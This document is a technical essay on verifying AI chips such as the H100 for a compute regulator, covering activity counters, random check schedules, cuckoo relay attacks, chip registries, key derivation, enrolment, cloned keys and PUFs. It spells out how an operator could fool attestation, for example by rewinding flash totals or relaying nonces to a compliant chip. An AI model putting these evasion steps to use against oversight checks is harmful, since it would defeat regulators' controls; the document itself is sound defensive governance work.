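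Ordinary TPM registers go back to zero at each reset, so a log that covers several resets needs a register that keeps its value without power. The code that writes each entry must also run before the firmware it records, ideally from read-only memory, because forbidden firmware would leave itself out of the log. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list an event log among the signed information in an H100 report, but NVIDIA's token has no claim for it.

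### How an operator can rewind an activity total

A firmware log can't expose a forbidden job run on permitted firmware. To expose one, a chip could keep running totals of its activity, such as hours of computation or bytes sent to other chips, and include them in numbered reports. The regulator would subtract the previous totals from the new ones to find the activity between reports. The H100 isn't set up for this, because NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode to keep attackers from using them to infer what a customer's program is doing. Coarse totals released once a day would probably reveal much less, but the chip would need separate counters for them.

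They would also need safe storage, because an operator can rewind a total just as they can rewind a report counter. If the chip saves its total in flash memory on the circuit board, with an authentication code that the operator can't forge, the operator can still restore an older copy of the total along with its valid code.

1. At noon on Monday the chip reports 10,000 hours of computation, in report number 57.
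2. The operator copies the flash memory and runs a forbidden job for 90 hours, which brings the total to 10,090.
3. The operator cuts the power, writes Monday's copy back and restarts the chip. The authentication code is valid, because the chip did produce it.
4. After three hours of permitted work, the chip signs report number 58 with a total of 10,003.

The regulator sees the next number in the sequence and a plausible total for a quiet week. Encrypting the flash memory would not prevent this, because the operator copies the contents without reading them. But the regulator's records already show a total of 10,000, so reporting a lower one would expose the rewind. More frequent reports therefore reduce how much a single rewind can hide.

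To prevent the rewind, the chip can tie each saved total to a one-way counter inside its protected hardware. Each time it saves the total, the chip adds one to the counter and writes the new number into the saved record. When it restarts, it accepts a record only if the record's number matches the counter. Monday's copy might have the number 700 while the counter has reached 790, so the chip rejects it. The chip must also flag the mismatch in its next report. If it restarted from zero without reporting this, the operator could reset the total unnoticed by erasing the flash.

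Fuses make a good one-way counter because nobody can restore a burned fuse, and the H100 already uses them to revoke old firmware. But each fuse records only one step. With 1,000 spare fuses, a chip could save its total daily for 2.7 years or hourly for 42 days. Frequent saving requires either rewritable memory on the chip, behind circuitry that only lets the stored value increase, or a separate security chip that shares a key with the GPU so that the operator can't substitute a blank security chip.

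The operator can also hide work by suddenly cutting the power. If the chip saves its total every hour, a cut after 59 minutes erases the record of nearly an hour's work, and the operator can do this repeatedly. The chip can prevent this by adding the coming hour to its saved total in advance and correcting the figure at the next save, so that a power cut makes the total too high.

### Random and fixed schedules

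Without records of this kind, the regulator learns only about the moments when it checks, so its chance of catching a violation depends on the schedule of checks. We assume for now that the operator can't restore the permitted configuration after a challenge arrives, so any check during a violation exposes it.

The regulator sends checks at unannounced random times, at an average rate λ. The chance of a check in the next minute is always the same, however recently the last one came. If we divide a violation of length d into n short slices, each slice has a probability of about λd/n of containing a check. The probability that no slice contains a check is (1 − λd/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λd) as the slices shrink. The regulator therefore checks the chip at least once during the violation with probability 1 − e^(−λd).

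| Length of violation | Random, hourly on average | Random, daily on average | Fixed hourly, known to operator | Fixed daily, known to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 4.1% | 0% if just under an hour | 0% |
| 6 hours | 99.8% | 22% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 days | Over 99.99% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Operators soon notice if the challenge always comes at noon. Against an operator who didn't know the schedule, a fixed daily check would do slightly better than a random one, catching a six-hour violation 25% of the time. The 100% figures also apply only if the violation is continuous. An operator who knew the schedule could restore the permitted firmware at 11:50 each day and switch back at 12:05. The chip would then be in violation for 99% of the year, and no check would find it.

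Choosing a random time within each calendar day isn't good enough either. After the day's check, the operator knows it is safe from checks until midnight, which is 12 hours away on average. To avoid this, the regulator can draw each waiting time as −ln(U)/λ, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and λ is the average rate of checks. If checks are daily on average, about 5% of waits will exceed three days. The regulator can add a check after a long silence without giving the operator a safe period.

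The chance of catching a violation depends on its total length, so splitting it into short episodes doesn't help the operator. If a chip breaks the rules for one hour a night over 30 nights, checks averaging one a day have a 71% chance of catching at least one episode. Spreading the work over many chips doesn't help either. If 200 chips break the rules for a single hour, and the regulator checks each one independently once a day on average, there is a 99.98% chance that at least one is checked during that hour.

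These probabilities never quite reach one. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* concludes that it is impractical for devices to catch all transient malware by measuring themselves repeatedly, even at random intervals, because the measurements would have to come faster than the quickest malware can arrive and leave. This is a serious objection where malware can steal a password in one second, but a large training run takes weeks, so a regulator can tolerate missing brief violations.

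### When the operator can restore compliance first

The table's percentages for random checks assume that the operator can't restore the permitted configuration in time after seeing the challenge. Let w be the time allowed for an answer and r the time it takes to restore that configuration and obtain a signed report. If r is shorter than w, the operator can always switch back in time, and those percentages all fall to zero, no matter how often the regulator checks.

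If r is longer than w, the checks still work. The operator can pass a challenge during the violation only if it arrives with less than w left until the permitted configuration is back. The probability of detection becomes 1 − e^(−λ(d − w)), where d includes the time spent restoring that configuration. With a 30-second deadline and hourly checks, the probability of detecting a one-hour violation falls only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

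Whether a deadline can be short enough depends on the type of violation. After a reset, the GPU has to wipe its memory, start its firmware and set up the driver again, so a deadline of a few seconds may well rule out a change of firmware. Stopping a program or restoring a dynamic state could take a fraction of a second, and no deadline that allows for ordinary internet delays would prevent either. Retries can also lengthen the deadline. If the regulator excuses a missed challenge and sends another ten minutes later, the real deadline is ten minutes.

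An operator who always restores the permitted configuration in time still loses work. Suppose each switch to that configuration and back takes ten minutes. A single chip then loses ten minutes a day to daily checks, or up to four hours a day to hourly checks. The loss is much greater for a training job on 200 chips that constantly exchange results, because one absent chip may hold up all the others. If each chip is checked daily at its own random time, an interruption comes every 7.2 minutes on average, which is less than the ten minutes each one lasts. The operator would have to use spare chips or have another chip answer the checks.

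Records that the operator can't rewind are a better remedy, because they reveal forbidden work even if the operator restores the permitted firmware before the next check. Restoring it adds another reset to the count and another entry to the log, and the hours of forbidden work remain in the total. The regulator will see this evidence at the next check, so the frequency of checks determines how soon it finds out.

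### The cost of checking repeatedly

A regulator could check each chip only once, when it first connects, as NVIDIA's customers do, but that check would cover the firmware only from the last reset up to the check. Even if a chip kept perfect internal records afterwards, the regulator would learn nothing from them until the chip reported again, and an operator could lose or destroy a chip whose log contained incriminating entries. With weekly checks, the regulator would notice the missing chip within a week.

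Hourly checks generate modest traffic. If a report and its certificates total 10 kilobytes, checking 1,000 chips every hour produces 240 megabytes a day. For 100,000 chips, the traffic averages 2.2 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream.

Interrupting the chip's work could matter more. *ERASMUS* (2017) notes that attestation on demand can be slow and takes a device away from its main task. This applies mainly to small devices that hash their own memory when challenged. The H100 signs stored values on a dedicated security processor, so its computing engines may not need to stop. If they did stop, even briefly, the lost time would multiply across chips for an honest operator just as it does for a dishonest one. A one-second pause each hour takes up 0.03% of a single chip's time, but 1,000 chips on one job, each pausing at a different moment, could hold up the job for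 1,000 seconds in every hour, or 28% of the time. Challenging all the chips at once would avoid most of this delay, and a later section looks at how to do so.

*ERASMUS* proposes to separate measuring from reporting. The device measures itself on a schedule, stores each result with the time and an authentication code, and hands over the whole set when the verifier asks, which takes almost no computation. This would suit a chip with an intermittent connection, since the regulator could have hourly measurements from a site that it reaches once a month. An operator who knew the schedule could remove forbidden firmware before each measurement, so the chip should choose the times itself, at random and in secret. It should also number the results so that the regulator would notice if the operator's host, which may be storing them, deleted the bad ones. If forbidden firmware stopped taking measurements,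 the regulator would find a gap in the times even though the chip's uptime showed that it had power.

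## The cuckoo attack: how a compliant chip can answer for another

An operator that can't restore the permitted configuration before the deadline can try to have a different chip answer the challenge. Security researchers worked out this trick for ordinary computers. In *Turtles All The Way Down* (2007), McCune, Perrig and colleagues proposed a small trusted gadget that a user would plug into a computer to check its software. They noted that even with a cable between the two, the computer could pass the request on to another machine. Bryan Parno named this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) and analysed why it succeeds.

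### Alice and the attacker's TPM

In Parno's example, Alice wants to know whether her PC has malware before she types a password into it. The PC contains a TPM, which can sign a nonce together with hashes of the software the PC has loaded. Alice trusts a simple device, such as a USB fob, to send the nonce and check the signature. She is confident that nobody has opened the PC. A certificate from the TPM's manufacturer shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in.

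The attacker has put malware on Alice's PC and owns a second machine, which has its own TPM and runs clean software.

1. Alice's fob sends a nonce to her PC.
2. The malware withholds the nonce from the PC's own TPM and forwards it to the attacker's machine.
3. The TPM in that machine signs the nonce along with the hashes of the clean software.
4. The attacker's machine returns the signed report and the certificate to the malware, which hands them to the fob.

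The fob finds a genuine certificate, the right nonce and good hashes, so Alice types her password and the malware captures it. Encrypting the password with the key she had just checked would not make her safer, because the attacker physically holds the TPM with the matching private key, and TPMs aren't built to withstand hardware attacks. Parno named the attack after the cuckoo, which replaces another bird's egg with its own.

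The attack works without breaking into the second TPM. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Presence Attestation*, assume that nobody has tampered with the remote device, and forwarding still defeats the check. They distinguish between existence, meaning that some genuine chip is answering, and residence, meaning that this chip is in the user's own device. A valid signature establishes only existence. They add that showing the chip's public key on the computer's screen wouldn't help, because malware could display any key and Alice doesn't know which one to expect.

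### How one computer comes out both trusted and untrusted

Parno expresses the problem in predicate logic. On(t, c) means that TPM t is in computer c, and CompSaysOn(c, t) means that computer c reports having TPM t. PhysSecure(c) means that c is physically secure, while TrustedT and TrustedC mean that Alice can trust a TPM or a computer. The symbol ∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "implies". He has six axioms:

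| | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(p) ∧ SaysSecure(p, c) → PhysSecure(c) | If a trusted person says a computer is physically secure, it is |
| 2 | On(t, c) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(c) → ¬TrustedT(t) | Alice can't trust a TPM in a physically insecure computer |
| 3 | On(t, c) ∧ PhysSecure(c) → TrustedT(t) | She can trust a TPM in a physically secure computer |
| 4 | On(t, c) ∧ TrustedT(t) → TrustedC(c) | She can trust a computer if she can trust its TPM |
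| 5 | On(t, c) ∧ ¬TrustedT(t) → ¬TrustedC(c) | She can't trust a computer if she can't trust its TPM |
| 6 | CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c) | If a computer reports that it contains a TPM, it does |

Axiom 4 is shorthand for the whole attestation procedure. Malware can still infect a computer that has a trustworthy TPM, but the TPM would reveal it during attestation.

Let C be Alice's PC, M the attacker's machine and T the TPM in M. Parno makes five assumptions:

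1. Alice trusts herself.
2. Alice says that C is physically secure.
3. T is in M.
4. M is not physically secure.
5. Malware makes C report that it contains T.

Assumptions 1 and 2 imply, by axiom 1, that C is physically secure. Assumption 5 implies, by axiom 6, that T is in C. Because T is a TPM in a physically secure computer, Alice can trust T by axiom 3 and C by axiom 4.

But under assumptions 3 and 4, T is in a physically insecure machine, so by axiom 2 Alice can't trust T. T is also in C by axiom 6, so by axiom 5 she can't trust C either. C is therefore both trusted and untrusted. T can be in both C and M because no axiom limits a TPM to one computer. In practice Alice doesn't know about M, so she follows only the first half of the argument and trusts her PC.

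To remove the contradiction, Parno has to give up an assumption or an axiom. Dropping assumption 5 would mean clearing the malware off the PC before running a check whose purpose is to find malware. He regards the first five axioms as fundamental to the problem. That leaves axiom 6, which accepts a possibly infected computer's own report of which TPM it contains. He can't simply delete it, because then Alice could never conclude that any TPM was in any computer. She needs better evidence, and Parno offers two replacements:

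HwSaysOn(t, c) → On(t, c)

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

Under the first rule, Alice relies on a hardwired connection to the TPM. Under the second, a person she trusts tells her which TPM is in the computer.

It might seem easier to disconnect the PC from the network during the check, so that the malware can't reach M. Parno shows that this isn't enough. His axioms and assumptions never mention a network, so the contradiction remains without one. The attacker can extract T's private key in advance and store it in the malware, along with T's certificate and a list of good hashes, and the malware can then imitate T perfectly while offline. (He also rejects timing the answer, because the TPMs of the day took half a second or more to sign; a later section returns to timing.)

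### What Parno's repairs would cost

Parno thinks the most secure fix is a new port wired directly to the TPM. Existing ports aren't suitable because software on the computer controls them. A USB device, for example, can't communicate until the host addresses it. With the new port, the user can't plug the fob into the wrong socket, and nobody has to keep a secret or update software. But manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector and build it into their computers, which Parno thinks is unlikely.

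A special button could instead start a small trusted program that connects the fob to the TPM. Malware can't override a physical button, but the computer would need extra hardware to check the program's signature. The user would also have to press the button before plugging in the fob. The fob can't detect the press, so malware could deceive anyone who plugged in the fob first.

The alternative is to give the user the TPM's key, or a hash of it, in advance. The manufacturer could print the hash on the case as a barcode, which people find easy to photograph. But a phone is complex and may itself have malware, and on a public kiosk someone could cover the barcode with another. The manufacturer could instead print the hash as letters and digits for the user to type into a simpler device, though the user might mistype it. Of the options that seemed plausible to deploy, Parno favours this one.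 A third party could also certify which TPM is in which computer, but it would first have to find out by one of the other methods.

Ozga, Faqeh and colleagues (2022) object in *SYNERGÍA* that buttons and barcodes need a person at the machine, which isn't practical in a data centre. This is a good objection to pressing a button for every check, but it is weaker if an inspector visits once and records each chip's key, because the regulator can then compare later reports with that record remotely. The inspector would have to read the keys without going through the operator's host, since the host could relay that request too. Printed labels are also less reliable in a data centre than on Alice's PC, because the operator has years to swap them.

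### The regulator's version, message by message

At the site with 1,000 chips, let F be one of the 200 chips in a forbidden configuration and G one of the 800 compliant chips. The operator owns both. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) defines relay attacks as those in which a compromised machine claims properties that belong to another system under the attacker's control, which fits this situation. Parno's attacker first has to infect Alice's PC, whereas the operator only has to change the software on its own host.

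1. The regulator draws a random 32-byte nonce and sends it to F's host. Nobody could have predicted the nonce, but the operator doesn't need to, because the regulator has just delivered it.
2. F's host forwards the nonce to G's host, and F never receives it. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so F and G may share a host, which then only has to address the request to a different card. In that case the relay doesn't even use a network.
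3. G's host gives the nonce to G in an ordinary request for a signed report. The request is identical to one the regulator might have sent to G.
4. G signs the nonce and its own measurements, which are good. The signature is new, and it covers the right nonce.
5. The report and G's certificates travel back through F's host to the regulator, which finds a valid signature, the correct nonce and permitted measurements, all within the deadline.

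The nonce has worked as intended, but it doesn't show which chip signed. Neither a longer nonce nor any ordinary deadline would change this. Ozga and colleagues cite an average round trip of 264 microseconds between two protected programs on the same network, and a 30-second deadline is more than 100,000 times as long.

Putting F's name in the challenge doesn't help either. If the regulator hashed its random number together with F's serial number and sent the result as the nonce, G would still sign it, because a chip signs whatever nonce its host supplies. The regulator has to check that the certificates that come back name F.

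Ozga and colleagues reached the same conclusion by formal analysis. They modelled TPM attestation with a new nonce for every request and any number of machines, and used a protocol-checking program to test whether an accepted report always comes from the TPM in the machine under test. The program found a counterexample in which the attacker owns two machines and the malicious one forwards the requests it receives to the honest one. They explain that this is possible because nothing in TPM attestation guarantees that the signing key belongs to the machine under test.

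They then repaired the protocol with a shared secret. While the computer starts, a protected program on the CPU generates a random number and mixes it into a register in the local TPM with a one-way hash. The program saves the expected register value in an encrypted file that only the same program on the same CPU can open. Later, it accepts a TPM's report only if the register matches the saved value. An attacker can't recover the random number from the register or reproduce the value in another TPM. They used the checking program to prove that the repaired protocol has the required property.

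*PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a related method. A protected program encrypts the verifier's nonce under a key that only programs on the same machine can derive. A report relayed from another machine fails because the nonce won't decrypt.

These repairs are hard for a regulator to adopt. Ozga and colleagues assume that nobody inside the data centre can attack the hardware, but here the suspect runs the data centre. The regulator would also need trusted software on the operator's host.

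### When any genuine chip is acceptable

How much a relay helps the operator depends on what the regulator knows and what it wants to establish. It helps most if the regulator accepts any genuine chip with good measurements, as NVIDIA's own checks do. The operator then needs few compliant chips. If a chip takes one second to sign and the deadline is 30 seconds, each chip can answer 30 simultaneous challenges, so 34 compliant chips could answer for the whole site. If the challenges arrive one at a time, a single chip is enough.

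Even without a registry, the regulator can refuse to accept the same key twice in one round, which leaves the operator 200 chips short. But a cloud customer can request reports with any nonce from the GPUs it rents, so the operator could rent 200 GPUs while the check lasts. Their identities would be genuine, and the regulator would have no list showing that they belonged elsewhere.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out this attack on working software in *TEE.fail*. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own, and used a signing key extracted from an Intel CPU to forge the CPU's part of the evidence. Two applications, one for hosting code notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any hardware protection.

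Reports that hide the chip's identity put the regulator back in this position even if it has a complete registry. McCune and colleagues explain that a verifier that learns a TPM's identity can track its user across transactions. To prevent this, version 1.2 of the TPM specification includes Direct Anonymous Attestation, which proves that a genuine TPM signed a report without revealing which one. Parno points out that this allows the cuckoo attack. An operator might ask for something similar to keep its customers or the size of its clusters confidential. Some anonymous schemes let a chip use a consistent pseudonym with each verifier, so the regulator could still detect repeats, but it couldn't tell a rented chip from one at the site.

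### When the answer must carry a named chip's key

Suppose the regulator now has a registry and asks for a report from F in particular. It accepts the report only if the certificates lead to F's device identity key. The operator can try several things:

- It can forward the challenge to G. The signature is valid, but the certificates identify G, so the regulator rejects the report.
- It can attach F's certificates to G's report. The signature then fails, because F's certified key didn't make it.
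- It can let F answer. The identity is right, but the measurements, which the operator can't edit, reveal the forbidden configuration.

Comparing keys with a registry therefore stops the operator from using G's good configuration to hide F's bad one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unresolved the related question of whether protected hardware can robustly attest to the identity of a specific chip or to the data the chip is processing. The hardware can robustly attest to identity as long as the private key stays in the chip.

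*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) applies the same comparison to CPUs. For each of its machines, an organisation signs a certificate containing the CPU's unique identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the manufacturer's evidence. In tests on Intel CPUs, the extra step took about 5 milliseconds, so a site with 1,000 chips would need about 5 seconds of extra computing per round.

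The comparison also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. As Sakurai explains, the manufacturer's certificates tie the key to the CPU it came from, so the key is useful only if that CPU is on the organisation's list. This protects a cloud customer well, because the listed CPUs are in guarded buildings that the thief can't enter, but it doesn't protect a regulator in the same way, because the operator has all the listed chips on its premises.

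The comparison fails if the operator has copied F's private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that extracting a key would let other chips impersonate the chip it belongs to. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from CPUs using equipment that cost under $1,000. They took keys from Intel machines whose security status was fully up to date, and could then use those keys to sign forged evidence on any CPU. They didn't extract a GPU's identity key, so their work doesn't show how hard that would be. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), propose identifying GPUs by their physical characteristics instead, an approach discussed in the next section.

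### When the claim is about location

Now suppose G is compliant and registered at a site in an approved country, but the operator has moved it abroad. The regulator sends its challenge to the registered site, a computer there forwards it to G, and G's report returns by the same route. The identity, nonce and measurements are correct. Comparing keys with the registry doesn't reveal the move, because the registered chip did sign the report. If G is 5,000 kilometres away, the detour adds about 50 milliseconds, which is negligible against a 30-second deadline.

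This matters for export controls because, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes, nobody can currently determine a chip's location or owner once it has been exported. The regulator needs to know the maximum distance to the answering chip, which it can find by timing the exchange much more precisely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges this method harder to fool than GPS, since an adversary would have to relay signals at the speed of light.

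A timing check is useful only if the regulator also checks the chip's identity. If the regulator accepts a quick answer from any genuine chip, the operator can leave one compliant chip at the approved site to answer for all the chips moved elsewhere. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* makes this point about network measurements and proposes tying the timed reply to a known physical device. A copied key defeats both checks if the identity check relies on keys alone. The operator can leave a program with G's key at the approved site, where it answers quickly and under the right identity while G works abroad.

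### When the claim is about which chip does the work

The operator may also have a chip U that the regulator doesn't know about, perhaps because someone smuggled it into the country. The operator declares that a job is running on G but runs it on U. When the regulator asks the machine running the job for a report, U's host forwards the challenge to G. G's report has the right nonce and good measurements, and it is signed with a registered chip's key. G may be in the next rack, in which case a location check passes as well.

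F fails the registry check because the regulator expects F's key. The regulator has no key to check U against, and the operator has declared G's key for this job. The operator therefore doesn't need to copy any keys, but it does need a registered, compliant chip to present for each unregistered one. If the chips signed records of their activity, an idle G would look suspicious, but the operator could keep G busy with harmless work.

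Sakurai describes an attacker with a similar aim, who wants a verifier to believe that a program runs on an organisation's machine when it runs on one the attacker can physically reach. Sakurai's scheme assumes that the attacker can't physically access the organisation's machines. But an operator who owns both machines can have the listed one answer for the other.

To rule this out, the regulator needs a link between G's key and the work itself. For example, a customer could encrypt a job's data so that only G can decrypt it, and U would be unable to do that job. A later section explains how to make such links and how relays can attack encrypted connections. This protects a customer who wants to know where their own data goes. It does less for a regulator, because an operator training its own model already has the data and can give U a second copy, so the link would show that G did the declared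 work but not that U was idle.

Two proposals for verifying AI development acknowledge this limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) aims to provide evidence about declared work and treats preventing undeclared computing as fully outside its scope. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), chips sign certificates for the work they do, which again leaves out undeclared clusters. The paper suggests closing the gap with tamper-proof chips that refuse to run forbidden work anywhere, but says tamper-proofing faces major technical challenges. Chips already in use would lack this protection, so the regulator would still need other ways to find them, such as sales records or inspections.

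The table sets out what a relay achieves in each case and which defence the regulator needs.

| What the regulator checks | What a relay achieves | Defence needed | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some genuine chip has good measurements | A few compliant chips answer for the whole site | Reports that reveal the chip's identity, and a registry to compare it with | A copied key or a false registry entry |
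| A named chip has good measurements | Nothing, because another chip's key doesn't match | The registry, with a nonce and a deadline, and keys that stay in the hardware | A copied key |
| A named chip is at a certain place | The chip answers from somewhere else | The registry, with precise timing of the answer | A copied key at the expected place |
| A named chip does certain work | A registered chip answers while an unregistered one works | A link between the chip's key and the work, and a separate search for undeclared chips | A second copy of the work on a chip nobody has found |

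## Tying the report to one physical chip

A registry stops most relays only if each private key exists in exactly one chip and the registry matches each key to the right chip. Before treating a signature as evidence about a particular chip, the regulator has to know how the key got into the chip, who else could have seen it, and what connects it to the package in the rack.

### Deriving keys from a fused secret

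Many chips start from a secret number in their fuses. A widely used standard for turning that number into keys is DICE, short for "device identifier composition engine", and Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the hardware side. After each reset, the engine runs before any firmware and is the only thing that can read the fused number, called the unique device secret (UDS). The engine hashes the first piece of firmware, mixes the hash with the secret, locks the secret away until the next reset, and passes only the result to the firmware:

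CDI = H(UDS | H(firmware))

The result is the compound device identifier (CDI), from which the chip can generate a key pair. H is a one-way function, so the firmware can't compute the secret from the CDI. Replacing the firmware changes the CDI and therefore the keys, and the new firmware never has access to the old keys.

Later stages of start-up can repeat the step. Caliptra is an open-source design for data-centre chips, with contributions from AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA. According to its publisher, CHIPS Alliance (2025), a Caliptra chip derives a sequence of keys, each of which certifies the next:

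1. The identity key depends only on the fused secret, and the manufacturer certifies it.
2. The owner's key also depends on random bits that the owner can have burned into spare fuses after delivery.
3. The start-up key also depends on the first firmware and on whether debugging is enabled.
4. The run-time key also depends on the firmware that the chip runs afterwards.

The H100's keys, as Gu and colleagues reconstructed them, follow a similar pattern with fewer layers.

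Layering limits the damage from some leaks. An attacker who learns the CDI for permitted firmware can impersonate the chip. But updating the first firmware produces a new CDI, which the attacker can't calculate from the old one, so the regulator can demand an update and reject reports from the old version. If the fused secret leaks, an update doesn't help, because the attacker can calculate the keys for any firmware.

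### Enrolment

Enrolment creates the registry entry that links a public key to a serial number, an owner and a site. How far the regulator can trust the entry depends partly on how the key pair was made. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) describes three basic methods, which differ in where a copy of the private key could remain.

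| Origin of the private key | Who could have a copy | Other weak points |
|---|---|---|
| The chip generates it | Nobody, if the chip never releases it | The chip's random numbers may be guessable |
| The factory generates it and installs it | Anyone with access to the factory's equipment | A factory that makes keys in advance has to store them |
| The chip and the manufacturer derive it from a shared seed | Anyone who obtains the seed | Seeds travel between companies in batches, often by courier |

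NVIDIA says it destroys all other copies of each H100's private key, which implies that such copies exist for a time. Examining the finished chip can't confirm that they were destroyed, so the regulator has to audit the factory or trust NVIDIA.

CHIPS Alliance warns of two ways to corrupt enrolment at the factory. The equipment that installs secrets could put the same secret into several chips. Or someone between the chip and the certificate authority could replace the chip's certificate request with their own, so that the manufacturer certifies a key that isn't in any chip. Version 2.0 of Caliptra protects the integrity of these requests. The regulator can find duplicated secrets by searching the registry for duplicate identity keys, because identical secrets produce identical keys. An inspector can detect a substituted request by connecting directly to the package, sending a nonce, and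 checking whether the reply verifies under the registered key.

Richardson notes that a thief who steals security chips in transit could use them to produce signatures that appear to come from the manufacturer's devices. An activation password gives little protection, since the device's firmware probably stores it unencrypted. The registry could mark each GPU as in transit and reject its reports until an inspector confirms its arrival. An operator could also falsely report a working chip as dead and, if the regulator deletes the key immediately, keep the chip after its key is gone from the registry. The registry should keep the entry open until the manufacturer or an inspector has received the chip package.

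Caliptra's owner key defends against someone who stole the fused secret before delivery. The owner has the chip burn new random bits into its fuses, resets it, registers the resulting key, and then refuses any other. The thief can't derive this key without the new bits. But the thief can forge the identity key's certificate for a false owner key, so CHIPS Alliance warns that the certificate can't be the only evidence during registration. A regulator must also guard against the owner. The chip should therefore draw the random bits itself, with an inspector present, so that the owner never learns them. Even then, the new key protects only against earlier copies of the fused secret, and the owner could still extract the new key later on its own premises.

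### When someone has copied a key

Any computer with a copy of a chip's private key can answer as that chip and pass every nonce check. The manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, but only after somebody notices the copy.

A counter inside the signed reports can sometimes reveal that a chip's private key has been copied. Security keys, the small devices people use to log in to websites, use the same idea. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) explains that most of these devices put a rising number in each signed message so that a website might detect a clone. According to the documentation for the login software Shibboleth, a number no higher than the stored one may mean that two copies of the private key are in use.

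Suppose someone copies a GPU's key just after report 57, and both the GPU and the copy then answer challenges.

| Day | Who signs | Number in the report | Highest number accepted so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The GPU | 58 | 57 | Accepted |
| Tuesday | The copy | 59 | 58 | Accepted |
| Wednesday | The GPU | 59 | 59 | Alarm |

Even if the copy had skipped ahead to number 500 on Tuesday, the GPU's 59 would still have raised the alarm on Wednesday. But the alarm doesn't show which of the two is the copy, and it comes a day after the false report passed.

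Firstyear (2021), discussing the web standard for security keys, warns against storing a counter value that has gone backwards, especially one that somebody has reset to zero. Counters are optional in that standard, and a device without one always sends zero, so a stored zero may switch the check off. A regulator should require a counter and never lower the stored number. If a chip sends a lower number, the regulator should suspend its identity until an inspector has examined the chip.

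This works when the people using the two copies don't coordinate, as with a thief and a victim. An operator who has copied the key of its own GPU controls both copies. It can let the second copy answer every challenge while the GPU runs a forbidden configuration and never reports. The regulator would still see the numbers rise without a break. An inspector who read the GPU's counter might find it at 58 when the regulator's record had reached 400, but the operator could close that gap beforehand by having the GPU sign 342 reports and discarding them.

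A chip could instead keep a running hash of every report it signs, including the measurements. The GPU's hash would then cover the forbidden configuration and wouldn't match the reports in the regulator's files. Only an inspector with a direct connection could make this comparison, and it would work only if whoever extracted the key couldn't also rewrite the hash. Counters alone are more useful against outsiders, such as a buyer of stolen keys who doesn't know what number the real chip has reached.

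### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can control. Two chips of the same design give different responses to the same input, called a challenge. Some chips get their secret seed from a PUF instead of from fuses, so they don't store the secret while the power is off.

In an arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race along paths designed to be identical. The challenge sets a row of switches, each of which sends the signals straight on or swaps their paths, and a circuit at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. The order depends on tiny differences in delay. When the signals arrive almost together, noise can reverse their order, so the same chip doesn't always give the same answer to the same challenge.

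A verifier therefore has to accept an approximate match. Its false-rejection rate is how often a chip fails to match its own enrolled response, and its false-match rate is how often a different chip matches that response. Suppose a response has 256 bits, 5% of them flip between readings of the same chip, and different chips agree on half of them by chance. A chip then differs from its own record in about 13 bits and from another chip's in about 128. If the verifier accepts up to 60 differences, the genuine chip practically never fails, and a wrong chip passes about once in 4 × 10^17 attempts. Real bits aren't fully independent, and heat makes more of them flip, so both error rates are higher in practice. A stricter limit would reduce false matches but reject more genuine chips.

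A private key has to be exactly right, so a chip that makes its key from a PUF needs error correction. At enrolment, the chip picks a random 128-bit key, repeats each bit 15 times, and combines the result with 1,920 PUF bits by exclusive-or, which outputs 1 wherever two bits differ. It stores the output openly. At each start-up, it reads the PUF again and combines the new reading with the stored data by exclusive-or. This recovers the repeated key bits, with an error wherever a PUF bit has changed. Taking the majority in each group of 15 corrects up to seven errors. If 5% of the PUF bits flip, the key comes out wrong about once in 43,000 start-ups. The stored data reveals how the PUF bits within each group relate to one another, which leaves one secret bit per group, or less if the PUF favours ones or zeros. Practical designs use more efficient codes on the same principle.

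Using the responses directly, without making a key, invites a modelling attack. An arbiter PUF with 64 switches has 2^64 possible challenges, so nobody can record every response. But the delays add up along the path, and 65 numbers are enough to describe the whole circuit:

response = sign(w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₆₅φ₆₅)

The w's are fixed differences in delay for this chip, and each φ is +1 or −1, which anyone can work out from the challenge. Someone who collects several thousand challenges and responses can use ordinary statistics to estimate the w's and predict the responses to other challenges. Combining several PUFs makes the model harder to learn but also makes the response noisier. A chip that uses its PUF only to make an internal key never reveals the responses, but the key is vulnerable to extraction whenever the chip uses it.

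### Fingerprints from ordinary GPUs

Nobody can add a PUF to a chip that is already in a data centre, but ordinary GPUs have manufacturing differences too, and software can measure some of them. In the best-known demonstration, which came from research on web privacy, *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page could tell nominally identical computers apart by timing their GPUs. The page has the GPU draw many points at once and gives one processing unit a slow calculation, so that this unit determines the total time. Repeating this for different units produces a list of times that serves as a hardware fingerprint.

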